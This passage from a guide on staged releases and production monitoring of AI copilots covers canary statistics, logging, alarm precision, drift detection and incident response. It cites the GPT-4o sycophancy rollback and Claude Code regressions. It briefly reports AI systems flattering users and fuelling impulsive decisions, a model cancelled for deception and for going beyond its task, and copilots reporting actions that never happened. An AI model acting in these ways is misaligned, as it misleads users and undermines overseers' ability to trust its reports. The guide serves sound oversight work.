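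The team won't learn much about very rare failures at either share. After 47 days at 1%, there is a 79% chance that a 1-in-100,000 failure hasn't appeared. After full release, it would appear every two days on average. If that failure is the loss of a folder, the team needs an undo period whatever the canary's results.

These figures also hold only if the team can recognise every failure. The grader in the previous section's example catches 90% of failures but also flags 1% of good answers. With that grader, a doubled failure rate raises the share of flagged answers only from 1.09% to 1.18%. Detecting that increase takes about 222,000 requests per group, or 44 days at a 10% share.

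### Many requests from the same people

The formula treats each request as independent evidence, but the 50 people in a 1% canary would each make 470 requests in 47 days. If one of them asks for the same report every morning and the new version always gets it wrong, those failures all have a single cause. The canary can also miss a fault, since one that affects only one user in 100 has a 60% chance of affecting none of the 50.

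Statisticians allow for this by dividing the number of requests by

1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

where *m* is the number of requests per user and ρ measures how alike one user's results are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. The team can estimate ρ from the old version's logs. Even with a ρ of only 0.01, the 23,500 requests from 50 people are worth about 4,100 independent ones. Waiting longer barely helps, because 50 people can never supply the equivalent of more than 5,000. With 500 people, the team reaches the equivalent of 23,500 in about nine days instead of five.

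Adding users is therefore better than adding days. The team should still cover at least one full working week, and a month-end if the finance department depends on the assistant. Colleagues who share files and templates will encounter the same faults, so 500 people from 20 departments provide better evidence than 500 from one.

### Agreeing when to stop

Before seeing any results, the team should write down its measures, thresholds, waiting times and the names of those who may stop the release. A bad number is easy to explain away once a launch date is close.

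For ordinary failures, a daily count is enough. The thresholds below assume the old rate of 1 failure per 1,000 requests.

| Share of users | Failures expected a day | Pause at | Chance of a false alarm that day | Chance of a pause that day if the rate has doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5 | 3 | 1.4% | 8% |
| 10% | 5 | 11 | 1.4% | 42% |
| 50% | 25 | 37 | 1.5% | 97% |

At 10%, this rule has an 80% chance of catching a doubled rate within three days. False alarms will be somewhat more common than the table shows because one user's failures tend to cluster. A false alarm delays the release by perhaps a day, so the team can accept a few.

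The team should choose one date for a formal comparison of the two groups and use the daily counts only to respond to emergencies. If it instead repeats a 5% test every day for ten days and acts on the first significant result, the chance of a false alarm rises to about 19%. The team also shouldn't increase the new version's share on the first good day, because even a bad version will have some good days by chance.

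A single severe failure, such as an unauthorised permanent deletion or a confidential email sent to an outsider, should stop the example assistant's release at any stage. The engineer on duty should be able to stop the release without asking anyone, but releasing the version to more users should need the agreement of a second person who isn't responsible for meeting the launch date.

### How a flattering model passed its A/B test

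OpenAI had most of these stages in place when it updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, in April 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update got through them.

The update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting flattery.

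Before release, the offline tests of the update generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for flattery and hadn't asked the testers to look for it. OpenAI released the update because of the good test results, despite the testers' doubts.

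The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it was clear that the model was not only praising people but also validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and encouraging impulsive decisions. Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began a rollback. The rollback took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable and avoid new problems. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

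User approval was the wrong measure because flattery makes people approve. OpenAI had also trained the update partly on thumbs-up ratings and then used the same kind of rating to judge it in the A/B test, so a model that had learned to win approval would do well. Users also give their approval when they read a response, while the harm from bad encouragement may come weeks later. In its first statement, OpenAI accepted that it had relied too much on short-term feedback.

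According to a New York Times report summarised by the news site The Decoder, OpenAI preferred the version, known internally as "HH", because users came back more often, even though the team responsible for the model's tone had warned that it was too sycophantic. OpenAI says its hands-on testers hadn't explicitly flagged sycophancy. The two accounts differ on how clear the warning was, but in both, OpenAI gave more weight to measurements of users than to the judgement of people who knew the product.

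If OpenAI had released the update more slowly but used the same measures, the release would probably still have gone ahead. A slower release might have reduced the harm, since at a 1% share about five million weekly users would have had the update over that weekend. But with fewer people complaining, OpenAI might have taken longer to notice the problem. A more direct remedy would have been a rule that blocks release when expert testers have an unexplained doubt.

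OpenAI promised something close to that rule, saying it would treat faults such as deception, hallucination and a bad personality as reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests looked good. It also planned to test for flattery, give more weight to hands-on use, add an opt-in "alpha" phase for some releases, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. It hadn't announced this update in advance because it expected little change. Willison (2025), who had found the company's first statement thin, compared the fuller account to a good report on a service outage.

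There is some evidence that OpenAI's practice has changed. In early 2025 it used its tests for deception mainly to track progress, and the results seldom blocked a release directly. In September 2026 it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra shortly before a planned October release. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model* (Ray, 2026) reports that the company had found high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond the task without checking back. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that the model did worse than its predecessor on two tests, which covered staying within its authority and reporting what it had done. A single cancellation doesn't prove that OpenAI applies the rule consistently, but it shows that bad behaviour can now stop a major release there.

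### Widening powers as well as users

A team can give a new version to all 5,000 users but let it do very little at first. The example assistant might start by listing the files it would delete and leaving the user to delete them. A wrong suggestion then wastes a few seconds of the user's time, and the team learns how often users choose differently from the assistant. Later the assistant could delete files after the user approves, and eventually it might delete some without approval.

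The last step, letting the assistant act without approval, can increase harm even if the model is no worse. Suppose the assistant proposes five wrong deletions a day and users catch four. When it acts alone, all five take effect instead of one.

The evidence for that step also takes time to collect. By the 3/*n* rule, the team needs about 3,000 deletions without a mistake to be 95% confident that fewer than 1 in 1,000 are wrong. At 500 deletions a day, that takes six days if all users have the new version, 60 days if 10% have it and 600 days if 1% have it. It therefore makes sense to release the version to more users before giving it more powers. Doing both on the same day would also make it hard to tell which had caused a new problem, as Anthropic found when changes to Claude Code overlapped.

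Because of approval fatigue, a long record of approvals isn't enough to justify more autonomy, so someone should compare a sample of the approved deletions with the original requests. The team should also decide separately for each action whether to allow more autonomy. When the model changes, the copilot should again require approval for irreversible actions until the new model has its own record.

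OpenAI limits what several of its products can do. Axios (2026) reports in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* that OpenAI slowed the model's release to allow more safety testing, then gave it to a limited set of organisations before paying customers. It kept the model's strongest cybersecurity abilities for a small group of trusted testers. In a much smaller example from OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, its coding assistant Codex began suggesting a next message to some subscribers in October 2026. They can accept the suggestion with one key but must still send it themselves.

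### How OpenAI released Dots

Dots can browse the web, send email and make purchases, so a faulty release could do real damage. OpenAI widened access over about two months in 2026.

| Date | Who gained access |
|---|---|
| 29 September | Adults on the Pro plans, outside the European Economic Area, the United Kingdom and Switzerland, and adults on Business Premium in supported markets. Enterprise customers got a beta version that was off by default |
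| November | Selected subscribers to Plus, which costs $20 a month |
| 2 December | Plus subscribers worldwide, and users in the European countries left out at first |

*Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, attributed this order to the computing power that Dots need and the chance to learn how people use them. Ortiz attributes the delay in Europe to regulatory approvals. A release by subscription tier can limit harm, but it isn't a random comparison. If Pro users had few problems, that could be due to their skill or the kind of work they do.

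The November trial described in *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide* (Keverenge, 2026) was a useful addition because it involved people from the group that was about to get access. But some of the experience from the first weeks was with a different system. Dots ran on GPT-6 Astra at launch, and Forlini reports that in November OpenAI began routing some tasks to models that use less computing power.

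Users can set limits on what a dot may do on its own. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) lists custom rules and a separate check before a dot acts. In the United States, subscribers can approve a dot's purchases through ChatGPT's Wallet. A new screen also lets users stop or redirect background tasks, which makes it easier to limit the damage when something goes wrong.

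Other OpenAI releases have been less gradual. On 7 October 2026, OpenAI began giving paying ChatGPT users GPT-6, and it planned to start with free users the next day. One day is enough to find a common crash in a product that large, but the fault in GPT-4o took longer to become clear. Paying users also got GPT-6 Sol while free users got GPT-6 Luna, so the early release couldn't reveal faults specific to Luna. A canary also has to cover every route to the product to limit harm. OpenAI released the web and mobile versions of ChatGPT Work, an agent that handles whole workflows, plan by plan, but opened the desktop version to every plan at once, according to The Decoder.

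### When a company buys its model

Most companies that build a copilot buy the model from a supplier, which also decides when to replace it. A company that connects to a model through an API can often choose a fixed version, which is called *pinning*. If it instead uses a general name that always points to the supplier's latest version, a new model can reach every user on the same day without any staged release. Even when the version is pinned, the supplier may change its safety filters or the software that runs the model, so the company should keep repeating its regression tests.

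A pinned version also has a retirement date. When OpenAI changed ChatGPT's default model in May 2026, paying users could keep the previous one for three months, according to Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026). API terms may differ, but suppose a company also has three months, or 13 weeks. If it allows two weeks for testing, two for staff use and the shadow run, two for a preview, and three and a half for the canary and wider shares, it has three and a half weeks left. That isn't enough time to start again with another model if the new one fails near the end. The company should therefore begin when the supplier announces the date, and finish while the old model is still available for a rollback. It also shouldn't plan around an unreleased model, since the supplier may cancel it, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra.

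A *fallback model* takes over when the usual one is unavailable. It needs the same tests as any new version, because an outage could otherwise switch all 5,000 users to an untested model at once. A fallback from another supplier is more likely to stay available during the outage, but the company must check that it is allowed to send its mail and files to that supplier. The harness can reduce the remaining risk by letting the fallback search and draft but not send or delete.

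A company that buys a finished copilot has less control, because it may not be able to pin the model and defaults can change. According to OpenAI's release notes, Codex's desktop app keeps a manually chosen model, but some people who use the standard presets in ChatGPT Work may get a different one. Administrators of Enterprise accounts can, however, give a new model to people with a particular role, so the example company could run its own canary by assigning that role to 50 randomly chosen employees.

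Administrators also have to watch for features that vendors turn on by default. Dots began as an optional beta for Enterprise customers. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, published on 2 December, describes them as enabled by default, while Ortiz reports that the default will change on 13 January. An administrator who wants staged access should check the setting now rather than rely on either date.

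### The risk to early users

A staged release is partly an experiment on its early users, as some people object, because the team is using them to learn whether the version is safe. But releasing the version to everyone at once would expose many more people to the same unknown faults. Suppose a new version of the example assistant gets one deletion in ten wrong. It would make 50 wrong deletions on the first day of a full release, compared with one every two days at a 1% share.

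That answers the objection to staging itself, but the people who go first still bear a risk for everyone else's benefit. Volunteers choose to take that risk, but they give less reliable evidence than the 50 users in a canary, who didn't ask for it. A fair compromise is to ask for volunteers when the copilot gains a new power, and to use random groups when the team has good reason to think a change is harmless. In both cases the company should tell people they have a new version, explain what might go wrong, and give them an easy way back to the old one. It should also restore anything they lose, and avoid choosing the same people first every time.

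Users' consent doesn't cover a customer who receives a misdirected email or an employee whose personnel file the assistant reads. To protect these people, early versions should have the narrowest powers. Releasing in stages also doesn't justify giving even 50 people a version that the team already believes is harmful.

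## Monitoring a copilot in use

Once everyone has the new version, its test results start to go out of date, and failures too rare to show up in a canary begin to appear. *Monitoring* means collecting and analysing records of real use to find these problems. It usually detects a failure only after the failure has reached a user, so it can't replace access limits or testing.

### What to record for each request

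Suppose the Leeds office receives last year's travel policy. To find out why, the team needs to know which documents the search returned, which model read them, and what the user changed before approving the email. A log that holds only the question and the answer can't settle any of this. A fuller record of the request might look like this:

| What to record | Example entry | What the team can learn |
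|---|---|---|
| Versions of the model, system prompt, harness, tools and search index | Prompt 41, index built at 06:00 | Whether failures began with a change |
| Sources retrieved | Travel policies for 2024, 2025 and 2026, with revision numbers | Whether the right document reached the model |
| Tool calls | "Send mail" to the Leeds office, with the 2025 file attached | Where the wrong choice entered |
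| Permissions checked | Deletion requires the user's approval | Whether the rules worked |
| User's response | Changed the greeting, approved after two seconds | Whether the user is likely to have checked the attachment |
| Final effect | Mail delivered, two files deleted | What someone has to put right |

*A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* recommends logging most of these items as well as prompts and answers. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) adds the version of the search index and the approval for each change to the system prompt. The record of the final effect should come from the mail server and the file store, because a copilot may report an action that never happened.

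These records are created in different systems, some of which belong to suppliers. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, lists such fragmented logging as a barrier to monitoring. The harness can help by giving each request a number and passing that number to every service involved. A company that buys a finished copilot can record only what the vendor reveals, which may not include which model answered.

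### The privacy of the log

Full transcripts make diagnosis easiest, but logging them would put the company's most sensitive mail in one place. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, part of an open standard for such logs, makes it optional to record the model's output and the system prompt.

Leaving out the text of conversations makes faults harder to trace. In August and September 2025, three faults in the systems that run Anthropic's Claude models made some of the models' answers worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* explains that privacy controls limited engineers' access to conversations, especially those users hadn't reported, so the engineers couldn't examine the ones they needed to identify or reproduce the faults.

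A reasonable compromise is to keep two logs. The first covers every request but holds only identifiers, versions, actions and results. It should identify the exact revision of each document, since someone may edit the document before the team investigates. The second log holds the text for perhaps 30 days, and the company limits who can open it and records each time someone does. After that period, the team keeps only text that a user has agreed to share when reporting a fault.

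The first log isn't anonymous even without names. Rao and colleagues cite a warning that times and details of activity could help an outsider identify a user. The log also records how quickly each employee approves requests, and a manager might be tempted to use it to judge staff. The company should forbid this, partly because employees who feel watched may switch to AI tools on their personal accounts, which the company can't monitor.

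### Four kinds of signal

A team can look for failures in four kinds of evidence.

| Signal | Examples | Can reveal | Tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical faults | Errors, timeouts, rising costs, extra steps | Broken tools and endless retries | Plausible wrong answers, and wrong choices between valid tools |
| User behaviour | Edits, repeated questions, restored files | Broken instructions and unwanted changes | Flattery, and errors that users don't notice |
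| Sampled grading | A person or model checks some of the answers | Invented facts, flattery and false reports of success | Rare failures, and mistakes that the grader would also make |
| Outcome checks | A program compares each cited policy with a list of those in force | Outdated sources and unauthorised actions | Harm that leaves no record |

Technical signals are easy to collect, but a tool can fail without producing an error. Kiro's *The hidden inefficiencies in AI coding (and how we find them)* describes an example from the company's coding assistant. The assistant searched for files with a pattern that most search tools apply to every subfolder, but Kiro's tool didn't. The tool found nothing and recorded the search as successful, so the assistant treated the files as missing. Counting empty results as well as errors would help a team notice such a fault.

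User behaviour is closer to what the team cares about, but harder to interpret. Cursor's *continually improving agent harness* describes a "Keep Rate", the share of the agent's code that remains in a project after fixed intervals. A low rate may mean that the code was bad or that the programmer changed plans, and code that remains may still contain bugs that nobody has found. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* suggests an alert when user satisfaction is high but leaks of personal data or evasions of the safety filter increase.

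Sampling reduces the cost of grading but usually misses rare failures. A grader that reads 5% of the example assistant's requests will see a 1-in-100,000 failure only about once every 40 days. Outcome checks can cover every request because a program does the comparison. The check for outdated policies needs only the source's revision number and a list of current policies that someone keeps up to date, so it can run without a model.

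None of the four signals directly reveals a failure of governance, such as unannounced access to a new drive. The team can find such failures by comparing the logged versions and permissions with the approved changes. If several agents share a job, the log also needs to include the instruction passed at each handoff.

### Why most alarms are false

When failures are rare, a grader's false alarms distort the measured failure rate, as in the earlier testing example. In daily monitoring, these false alarms also take up people's time. Suppose the example assistant handles 50,000 requests a day and fails on one in 1,000. A grader reads every request, catches 95% of failures and wrongly flags 1% of good answers. Each day it catches about 47 of the 50 failures but also flags about 500 of the 49,950 good answers, so only about 9% of its alarms are real.

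If *p* is the failure rate, *s* the share of failures caught and *f* the share of good answers flagged, then

share of alarms that are real = *sp* / (*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

With a failure rate of one in ten, 91% of the same grader's alarms would be real, compared with fewer than 1% at a rate of one in 10,000. The alarms therefore become less trustworthy as the copilot improves, even if the grader is as accurate as it was in validation.

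At three minutes each, 547 alarms take 27 hours to review, which is more than three people can do in a working day. Reviewers would soon learn that almost every alarm is false, and could start dismissing real ones. Older systems have this problem too. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 academic and industry sources, 15 of which reported trouble with alert quality or thresholds.

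The team can send the flagged answers through a second check, or have people read only the alarms that involve risky actions. In the example company, about 3,000 requests a day, or 6%, involve sending something outside the company or deleting a file. The last row of the table assumes that those requests also produce 6% of the alarms.

| Arrangement | Alarms for people to read | Real failures among them | Hours of work a day |
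|---|---|---|---|
| First grader only | 547 | 47 | 27 |
| Equally accurate second grader with independent errors | 50 | 45 | 2.5 |
| Second grader that repeats half the false alarms | 295 | 45 | 15 |
| Risky actions only, no second grader | 33 | 3 | 1.6 |

A second check can be slow and expensive because it handles only 547 requests. A program that compares the actions in the log with the request is more likely to make errors independent of the first grader's than another grader built on the same model.

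Reading only the risky alarms saves the most time, but 91% of those alarms are still false, and 44 real failures go unread. Leaving those failures unread is acceptable if they are minor and someone reads a sample of them. The team can use some of the time saved to make the grader more sensitive to risky actions, accepting more false alarms there.

An alarm raised after an irreversible action is too late. Pan and colleagues recommend passing every tool call through a separate check that the agent can't disable and that responds more strongly as the risk rises. The check might log more detail, pause the action, ask a person, block the action or isolate the whole system. If the grader ran before each of the 3,000 risky requests took effect, its false alarms would delay about 30 of them a day, or one per user about every eight months.

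### Sorting findings by severity

Sorting thousands of alarms requires agreed severity levels. Boston and colleagues adapted four levels from an American military safety standard. These levels are coarser than FMEA scores, but each leads to a specific response.

| Level | Effect of the failure | Response |
|---|---|---|
| L1, catastrophic | The whole process is unreliable | Stop automatic work and escalate at once |
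| L2, critical | Results are materially wrong or miss something important | A person reviews them before anyone relies on them |
| L3, marginal | Results are worse but usable | Review a sample periodically |
| L4, negligible | There is little practical effect | Handle automatically or defer |

Boston and colleagues tested the levels on an AI system for auditors, which checks whether a company has recorded its debts in the right period. They generated 120 bundles of ten documents each for fictional manufacturers. Twenty bundles were clean, and each of the other 100 contained one deliberate error, such as a wrong total or an impossible sequence of dates. The errors ranged from obvious to very subtle. They ran the system once on each clean bundle and twice on each of the others, with and without the error, for a total of 220 runs.

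The system had two known integration defects. It treated every document as an invoice, and the component that compared documents received nothing to compare. The monitors used fixed rules and statistics rather than a language model, and most flagged any measurement at least two standard deviations from the average.

| What the monitors compared | Findings | Pattern | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents within one run | 10,136 | Nearly the same number in every run | All L3 |
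| One run with the others | 97 | One or two in 41% of runs, none in the rest | 23 at L2, 74 at L3 |
| Documents declared and documents processed | 220 | Exactly one in every run | All L2 |

Boston and colleagues couldn't tell the runs with errors from the clean ones, though they had expected the findings to vary more when a bundle contained an error. The system mishandled every document in the same way, so the monitors reported the same problems whether or not the data contained an error. The researchers expect a defect that appears only sometimes, such as one that cuts off long documents, to hide fewer errors.

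Similarly, if a fault in the example assistant's harness removed the revision number from every document, a check for outdated policies might flag every policy answer, right or wrong. The team would have to repair that fault before the check could identify answers based on outdated policies.

Fixed rules sent all 10,210 L3 findings to automatic tracking and all 243 L2 findings to people. Boston and colleagues describe this as a 43-fold reduction in analysts' work. But 220 of the 243 came from a fault in the simulation, which counted hidden files created by Apple's operating system as documents. The other 23 concerned the audit system itself.

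The reduction also doesn't show that the right findings reached people. Each monitor started with a suggested severity, and the rules followed it. More than 10,000 of the findings in automatic tracking pointed to the invoice defect, a defect that helped make the system unable to detect any errors. Each finding was marginal on its own, but together they were evidence of the system's most important fault. A team should therefore group identical findings, give the group its own severity level, and assign it to one person.

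The study used invented data, one early system and one auditing task. Four of its five authors work at Reins AI, a company that specialises in the reliability of such systems. The study supports repairing constant faults before looking for subtle ones, but it can't show how much work sorting by severity would save in a real company.

### Drift and sentinel cases

*Drift* is a gradual or sudden change in a system's inputs or behaviour. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that drift can begin in users' prompts, the model, the search, the tools, the refusal policy, or how users respond to answers. Teams detect drift by comparing recent records with a baseline. A more sensitive detector finds real changes sooner but gives more false alarms.

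A standard method, published by the statistician E. S. Page in 1954, keeps a running total of how far each day's count exceeds an allowance. Suppose users of the example assistant normally restore four deleted files a day, mostly because they have changed their minds. If *x*ₜ is the number restored on day *t*, the team might calculate

*S*ₜ = max(0, *S*ₜ₋₁ + *x*ₜ − 6)

and investigate when *S* reaches 5. Counts of 7, 8 and 8 on three successive days would raise the total to 1, 3 and then 5. A rule that waited for ten restorations in one day would have missed all three. If restorations are independent, the running total gives a false alarm about every 170 days and detects a doubling in about three days on average.

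The team can also look for drift in what people ask. Software converts each request into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compares this month's embeddings with last month's. A difference may be harmless. For example, the finance department asks different questions at the end of the year. *Concept drift* is harder to detect because people ask the same questions but the right answer has changed, as happens when the company changes its travel policy. Only two of the 94 sources that Naveed and colleagues reviewed covered monitoring for concept drift.

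Teams can detect this with *sentinel cases*, fixed questions with known answers that they regularly ask the live system. For the example assistant, a test account could ask every hour for the hotel limit in Leeds. Unlike a regression test before release, this check uses the same documents, servers and settings as real users. When the policy changes, the department that owns it should update the expected answer in the same step as publishing the new version.

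A sentinel case can reveal a fault only if the fault affects it. One of Anthropic's faults initially sent 0.8% of requests for one model to the wrong type of server. With a hundred sentinel requests a day, there would have been only a 55% chance each day that at least one reached such a server. Even then, the answer might have been right, because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Anthropic now plans to run its quality tests continuously on the live system, which should provide more chances to find such a fault.

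### When the average hides a failing group

The 0.8% figure also gives a poor idea of what users experienced. Anthropic estimates that about 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server while the fault lasted. Some had many, because once a conversation reached the wrong server, later messages tended to go there too. After a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic, the share of affected requests rose to 16% in the worst hour.

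An average can improve while one group's results get much worse. Suppose the example assistant has minor failures on 2% of requests everywhere. A faulty update to the Leeds folder then raises the rate to 10% for the 100 people in Leeds, while a better prompt lowers it to 1.8% for everyone else. The overall rate falls from 2% to 1.96%, but a team that counted Leeds separately would clearly see failures there rise from 20 a day to 100.

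The team should therefore break its results down by department, task, language and software version. Twenty departments and ten kinds of task already make 200 groups, and if each had a 5% chance of a false alarm, the team would get about ten false alarms every time it looked. The team can set a stricter threshold, or wait to see whether the difference persists the next day, unless the possible harm is severe. It should also avoid reporting on groups so small that the figures would expose one person's work.

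### Complaints as a signal

Users noticed faults in Claude before Anthropic's tests detected them. Complaints began in early August 2025, but Anthropic couldn't at first distinguish them from the usual variation in feedback and didn't investigate until late August. Three overlapping faults produced different symptoms on different platforms. Some users received Thai or Chinese characters in answers to English questions, while others saw no problem. When complaints rose sharply on 29 August, Anthropic didn't immediately connect them with that day's traffic change. Complaints about Claude Code in 2026 also took weeks to trace, according to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*.

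Most users who experience a failure never report it. Anthropic describes user feedback as sparse, self-selected and weighted towards severe problems, and notes that users rarely explain what went wrong. Workshop participants in Rao and colleagues' report expected people to ignore pop-up surveys or answer only when unhappy. A fall in complaints is therefore weak evidence of improvement, since users may have given up reporting.

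Suppose the example company normally receives 30 complaints a day about its assistant. A new fault affects 0.8% of requests, or 400 a day, and one in 50 of those leads to a complaint. That adds eight complaints a day, and a day with 38 would not look unusual. Over two weeks, the extra 112 complaints would be hard to explain by chance, but by then the fault would have affected 5,600 requests.

The team can find the fault much sooner by using the log. If each complaint includes its request number, the team can look up which server handled the request. A server that handles 0.8% of requests should account for about one of the usual complaints every four days. Eight or more in one day would stand out, even though the total looked normal.

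A "report a problem" button should attach the request number automatically and ask whether the user will share the text. If the user agrees, engineers will also have permission to read the conversations they most need. A few fixed choices, such as "wrong source" or "did something I didn't ask for", make reports easier to group than a thumbs-down does. Users still won't report errors they don't notice, or flattery.

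### How well monitoring tools work

A company can buy software for much of this, but there is little evidence of how well it works. Of the 94 sources in Naveed and colleagues' review, 78 presented a monitoring method or tool. Of those 78, 45 offered no formal evaluation, 24 reported tests on stored data or in controlled conditions, and only nine reported an evaluation in live use. The evidence was weakest for generative AI, where much of it consisted of vendors' claims. A vendor's claim that thousands of teams use its product, for example, doesn't show how many failures the product finds.

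The tools also cover only parts of a system. Naveed and colleagues divided a deployed system into five layers, from data preparation to business effects, and found no source that monitored all five. The most often reported difficulty was tracing a problem to its cause among connected parts, followed by gaps in skills and responsibility. Most detection and alerting is now automated, but people still do most of the investigating.

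Rao and colleagues reached similar conclusions from three workshops in 2025 and a review of 87 papers. Workshop participants wanted trusted standards and were often unsure what to measure. They raised problems with human users more often than the research literature did, including the difficulty of learning how people behave differently as they get used to a system. Copilot users may stop checking its work, for example, and most monitoring products would not measure that.

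Before relying on a monitor, a team can test it by introducing faults into a copy of the system. For example, the team might restore an outdated policy, make the search return nothing, or have the assistant delete a file that no request mentioned. The team then records which faults raise an alarm, how long each alarm takes, and whether it reaches someone who can act on it. One workshop participant pointed out that it is often unclear what to do when a monitor finds an anomaly. Before switching on each alarm, the team should therefore name who will receive it and write down what that person should do first.

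## Responding to an incident and preventing a repeat

The person who receives an alarm should usually stop the harm first, even before anyone knows its cause. Suppose an update to the example assistant goes live at nine on a Tuesday morning, and one deletion in ten is now wrong. With 500 deletions spread over an eight-hour day, the assistant wrongly deletes about six files an hour. By eleven, three people have reported missing files. The team should then work in roughly this order:

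1. *Contain the failure.* Switch off deletion.
2. *Preserve records.* Save the logs and the exact versions of the model, prompt and harness. Suspend any automatic clean-up, including the end of the undo period.
3. *Tell those affected.* Explain what has happened, what they should check, and when they will hear more.
4. *Reproduce the failure.* Repeat the requests that went wrong, using copies of the same files.
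5. *Find the causes.* Ask what went wrong, and also why the tests and the staged release missed it.
6. *Fix them.* Repair the software and restore what people lost.
7. *Add a test.* It should fail on the faulty version and pass on the repaired one.
8. *Check that the fix worked.* Compare failure rates in real use before and after the repair.

Reproducing a failure can take many attempts. If the fault appears in one run in 20, the team needs 59 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it. After the repair, the team needs another 59 runs without the fault to be equally confident that it now occurs in fewer than one run in 20.

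### Ways to contain a failure

| Action | Usual speed | Side effects | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch off a feature | Minutes | Everyone loses the feature, even where it worked well | Someone must have built the switch beforehand |
| Change the system prompt | Minutes to hours | Unrelated behaviour may change | The model may not follow the new instruction |
| Cut permissions | Minutes, though existing tokens may keep working | Other tasks that need the same access fail | It doesn't stop bad advice |
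| Roll back | Minutes to a day or more | Users lose the new version's improvements, including security fixes | The old version must still be available and work with current data |

The assistant would wrongly delete about 12 more files during a two-hour rollback, but fewer than one on average if the engineer switches off deletion within five minutes. The engineer should therefore switch off deletion first, then roll back, and turn deletion back on once the old version is running properly.

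A prompt change suits faults of tone, such as GPT-4o's flattery, better than wrong deletions, because the model may ignore the new line.

A rollback can also fail when the team needs it. IsDown's *Users are unable to submit a prompt in Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat* (2026) reproduces Microsoft's updates on a fault that stopped some people from using the service. The fault began at 04:00 UTC on Friday 12 June 2026, but Microsoft first posted a notice at 06:17 on Monday. Engineers blamed a change in how the service authorised users and reversed it that afternoon, but the errors continued. By 18:58 they had traced the fault to a recent software build and begun rolling it back on a small part of the system. Two hours later, a problem in the software that installs new versions was blocking the rollback. They then disabled the faulty code through a configuration setting, and by 22:51 the service was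 improving.

Customers had meanwhile received the wrong explanation. On Microsoft's support site, Jess-Q (2026) linked the root cause to the authorisation change. Seven hours later, Nguyen (2026) gave the corrected cause in *Copilot returning error something went wrong*. A notice should call the cause "suspected" until a repair has stopped the errors.

A rollback can't undo sent emails, deletions or decisions that people based on wrong answers. It also leaves in place whatever the faulty version wrote. Suppose that version put the wrong hotel limit into 40 meeting summaries. The restored version's search will find those summaries, and its answers may repeat the mistake. The team therefore has to use the log to list and correct everything the faulty version created or changed.

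### Three changes to Claude Code

A failure is harder to contain when nobody can tell when it began or whether it has a single cause. In March and April 2026, many users complained that Anthropic's coding assistant, Claude Code, had got worse. Anthropic eventually traced the complaints to three separate changes.

| Change | In effect in 2026 | Purpose | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium reasoning effort by default, instead of high | 4 March to 7 April | To shorten waits that made the screen appear frozen | Users found Claude Code less intelligent |
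| Removal of old reasoning after an idle hour | 26 March to 10 April | To make it faster to resume a session | A bug removed reasoning on every later turn |
| A length limit in the system prompt | 16 to 20 April | To make Claude Opus 4.7 less wordy | Scores on one evaluation fell by 3% |

Reasoning effort controls how long the model thinks before it answers. Anthropic's tests had shown that medium effort made the model slightly less intelligent but much faster on most tasks. Anthropic announced inside the product that medium was the new default and let users switch back, but most didn't. Its mistake was to underestimate how much users would mind the loss of intelligence.

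The second change contained a programming error. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation so that its reasons for each edit remain available. Anthropic's servers also temporarily store recently processed text, which makes the next request faster and cheaper. That stored copy is gone after an idle hour, so Anthropic decided to remove old reasoning once at that point, so there would be less text to reprocess.

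Instead, once a session had been idle for an hour, every later request kept only the latest block of reasoning. If the user sent a message while Claude was using a tool, Claude lost even the reasoning behind its current step. As it worked, Claude had less and less record of why it had made its choices, and users saw it forget things, repeat itself and use tools oddly. Anthropic believes that repeatedly removing reasoning also stopped the servers from reusing stored text, which would explain why some customers used up their allowances unusually fast.

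The length limit in the prompt was 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in a final answer, unless the task needed more. It passed several weeks of internal testing. During the investigation, Anthropic ran ablations of the prompt with a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed the 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the limit.

### Why the cause took weeks to find

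Each change affected different people at different times. A programmer who had chosen high effort would not have noticed the new default, and one who never left a session idle for an hour would not have encountered the bug. Both problems were present from 26 March to 7 April, but none of the three changes was in effect between 10 and 16 April. Together, the complaints looked like a vague, inconsistent decline. Anthropic began investigating in early March but at first couldn't distinguish the reports from normal variation in feedback.

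Anthropic's own use of Claude Code didn't reproduce the problem either. Many staff used a version for testing new features instead of the public one. An internal-only experiment made the reasoning bug harder to reproduce. An unrelated change to how Claude Code displays reasoning also hid the bug in most command-line sessions, even when staff tested a public build. The bug had passed human and automated reviews and several kinds of automated test. Finding and confirming its cause took more than a week.

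Anthropic later gave the faulty code to its automated review tool. With access to the related code, Opus 4.7 found the bug, but Opus 4.6 didn't. This is encouraging, but it is only one bug, which Anthropic already knew about.

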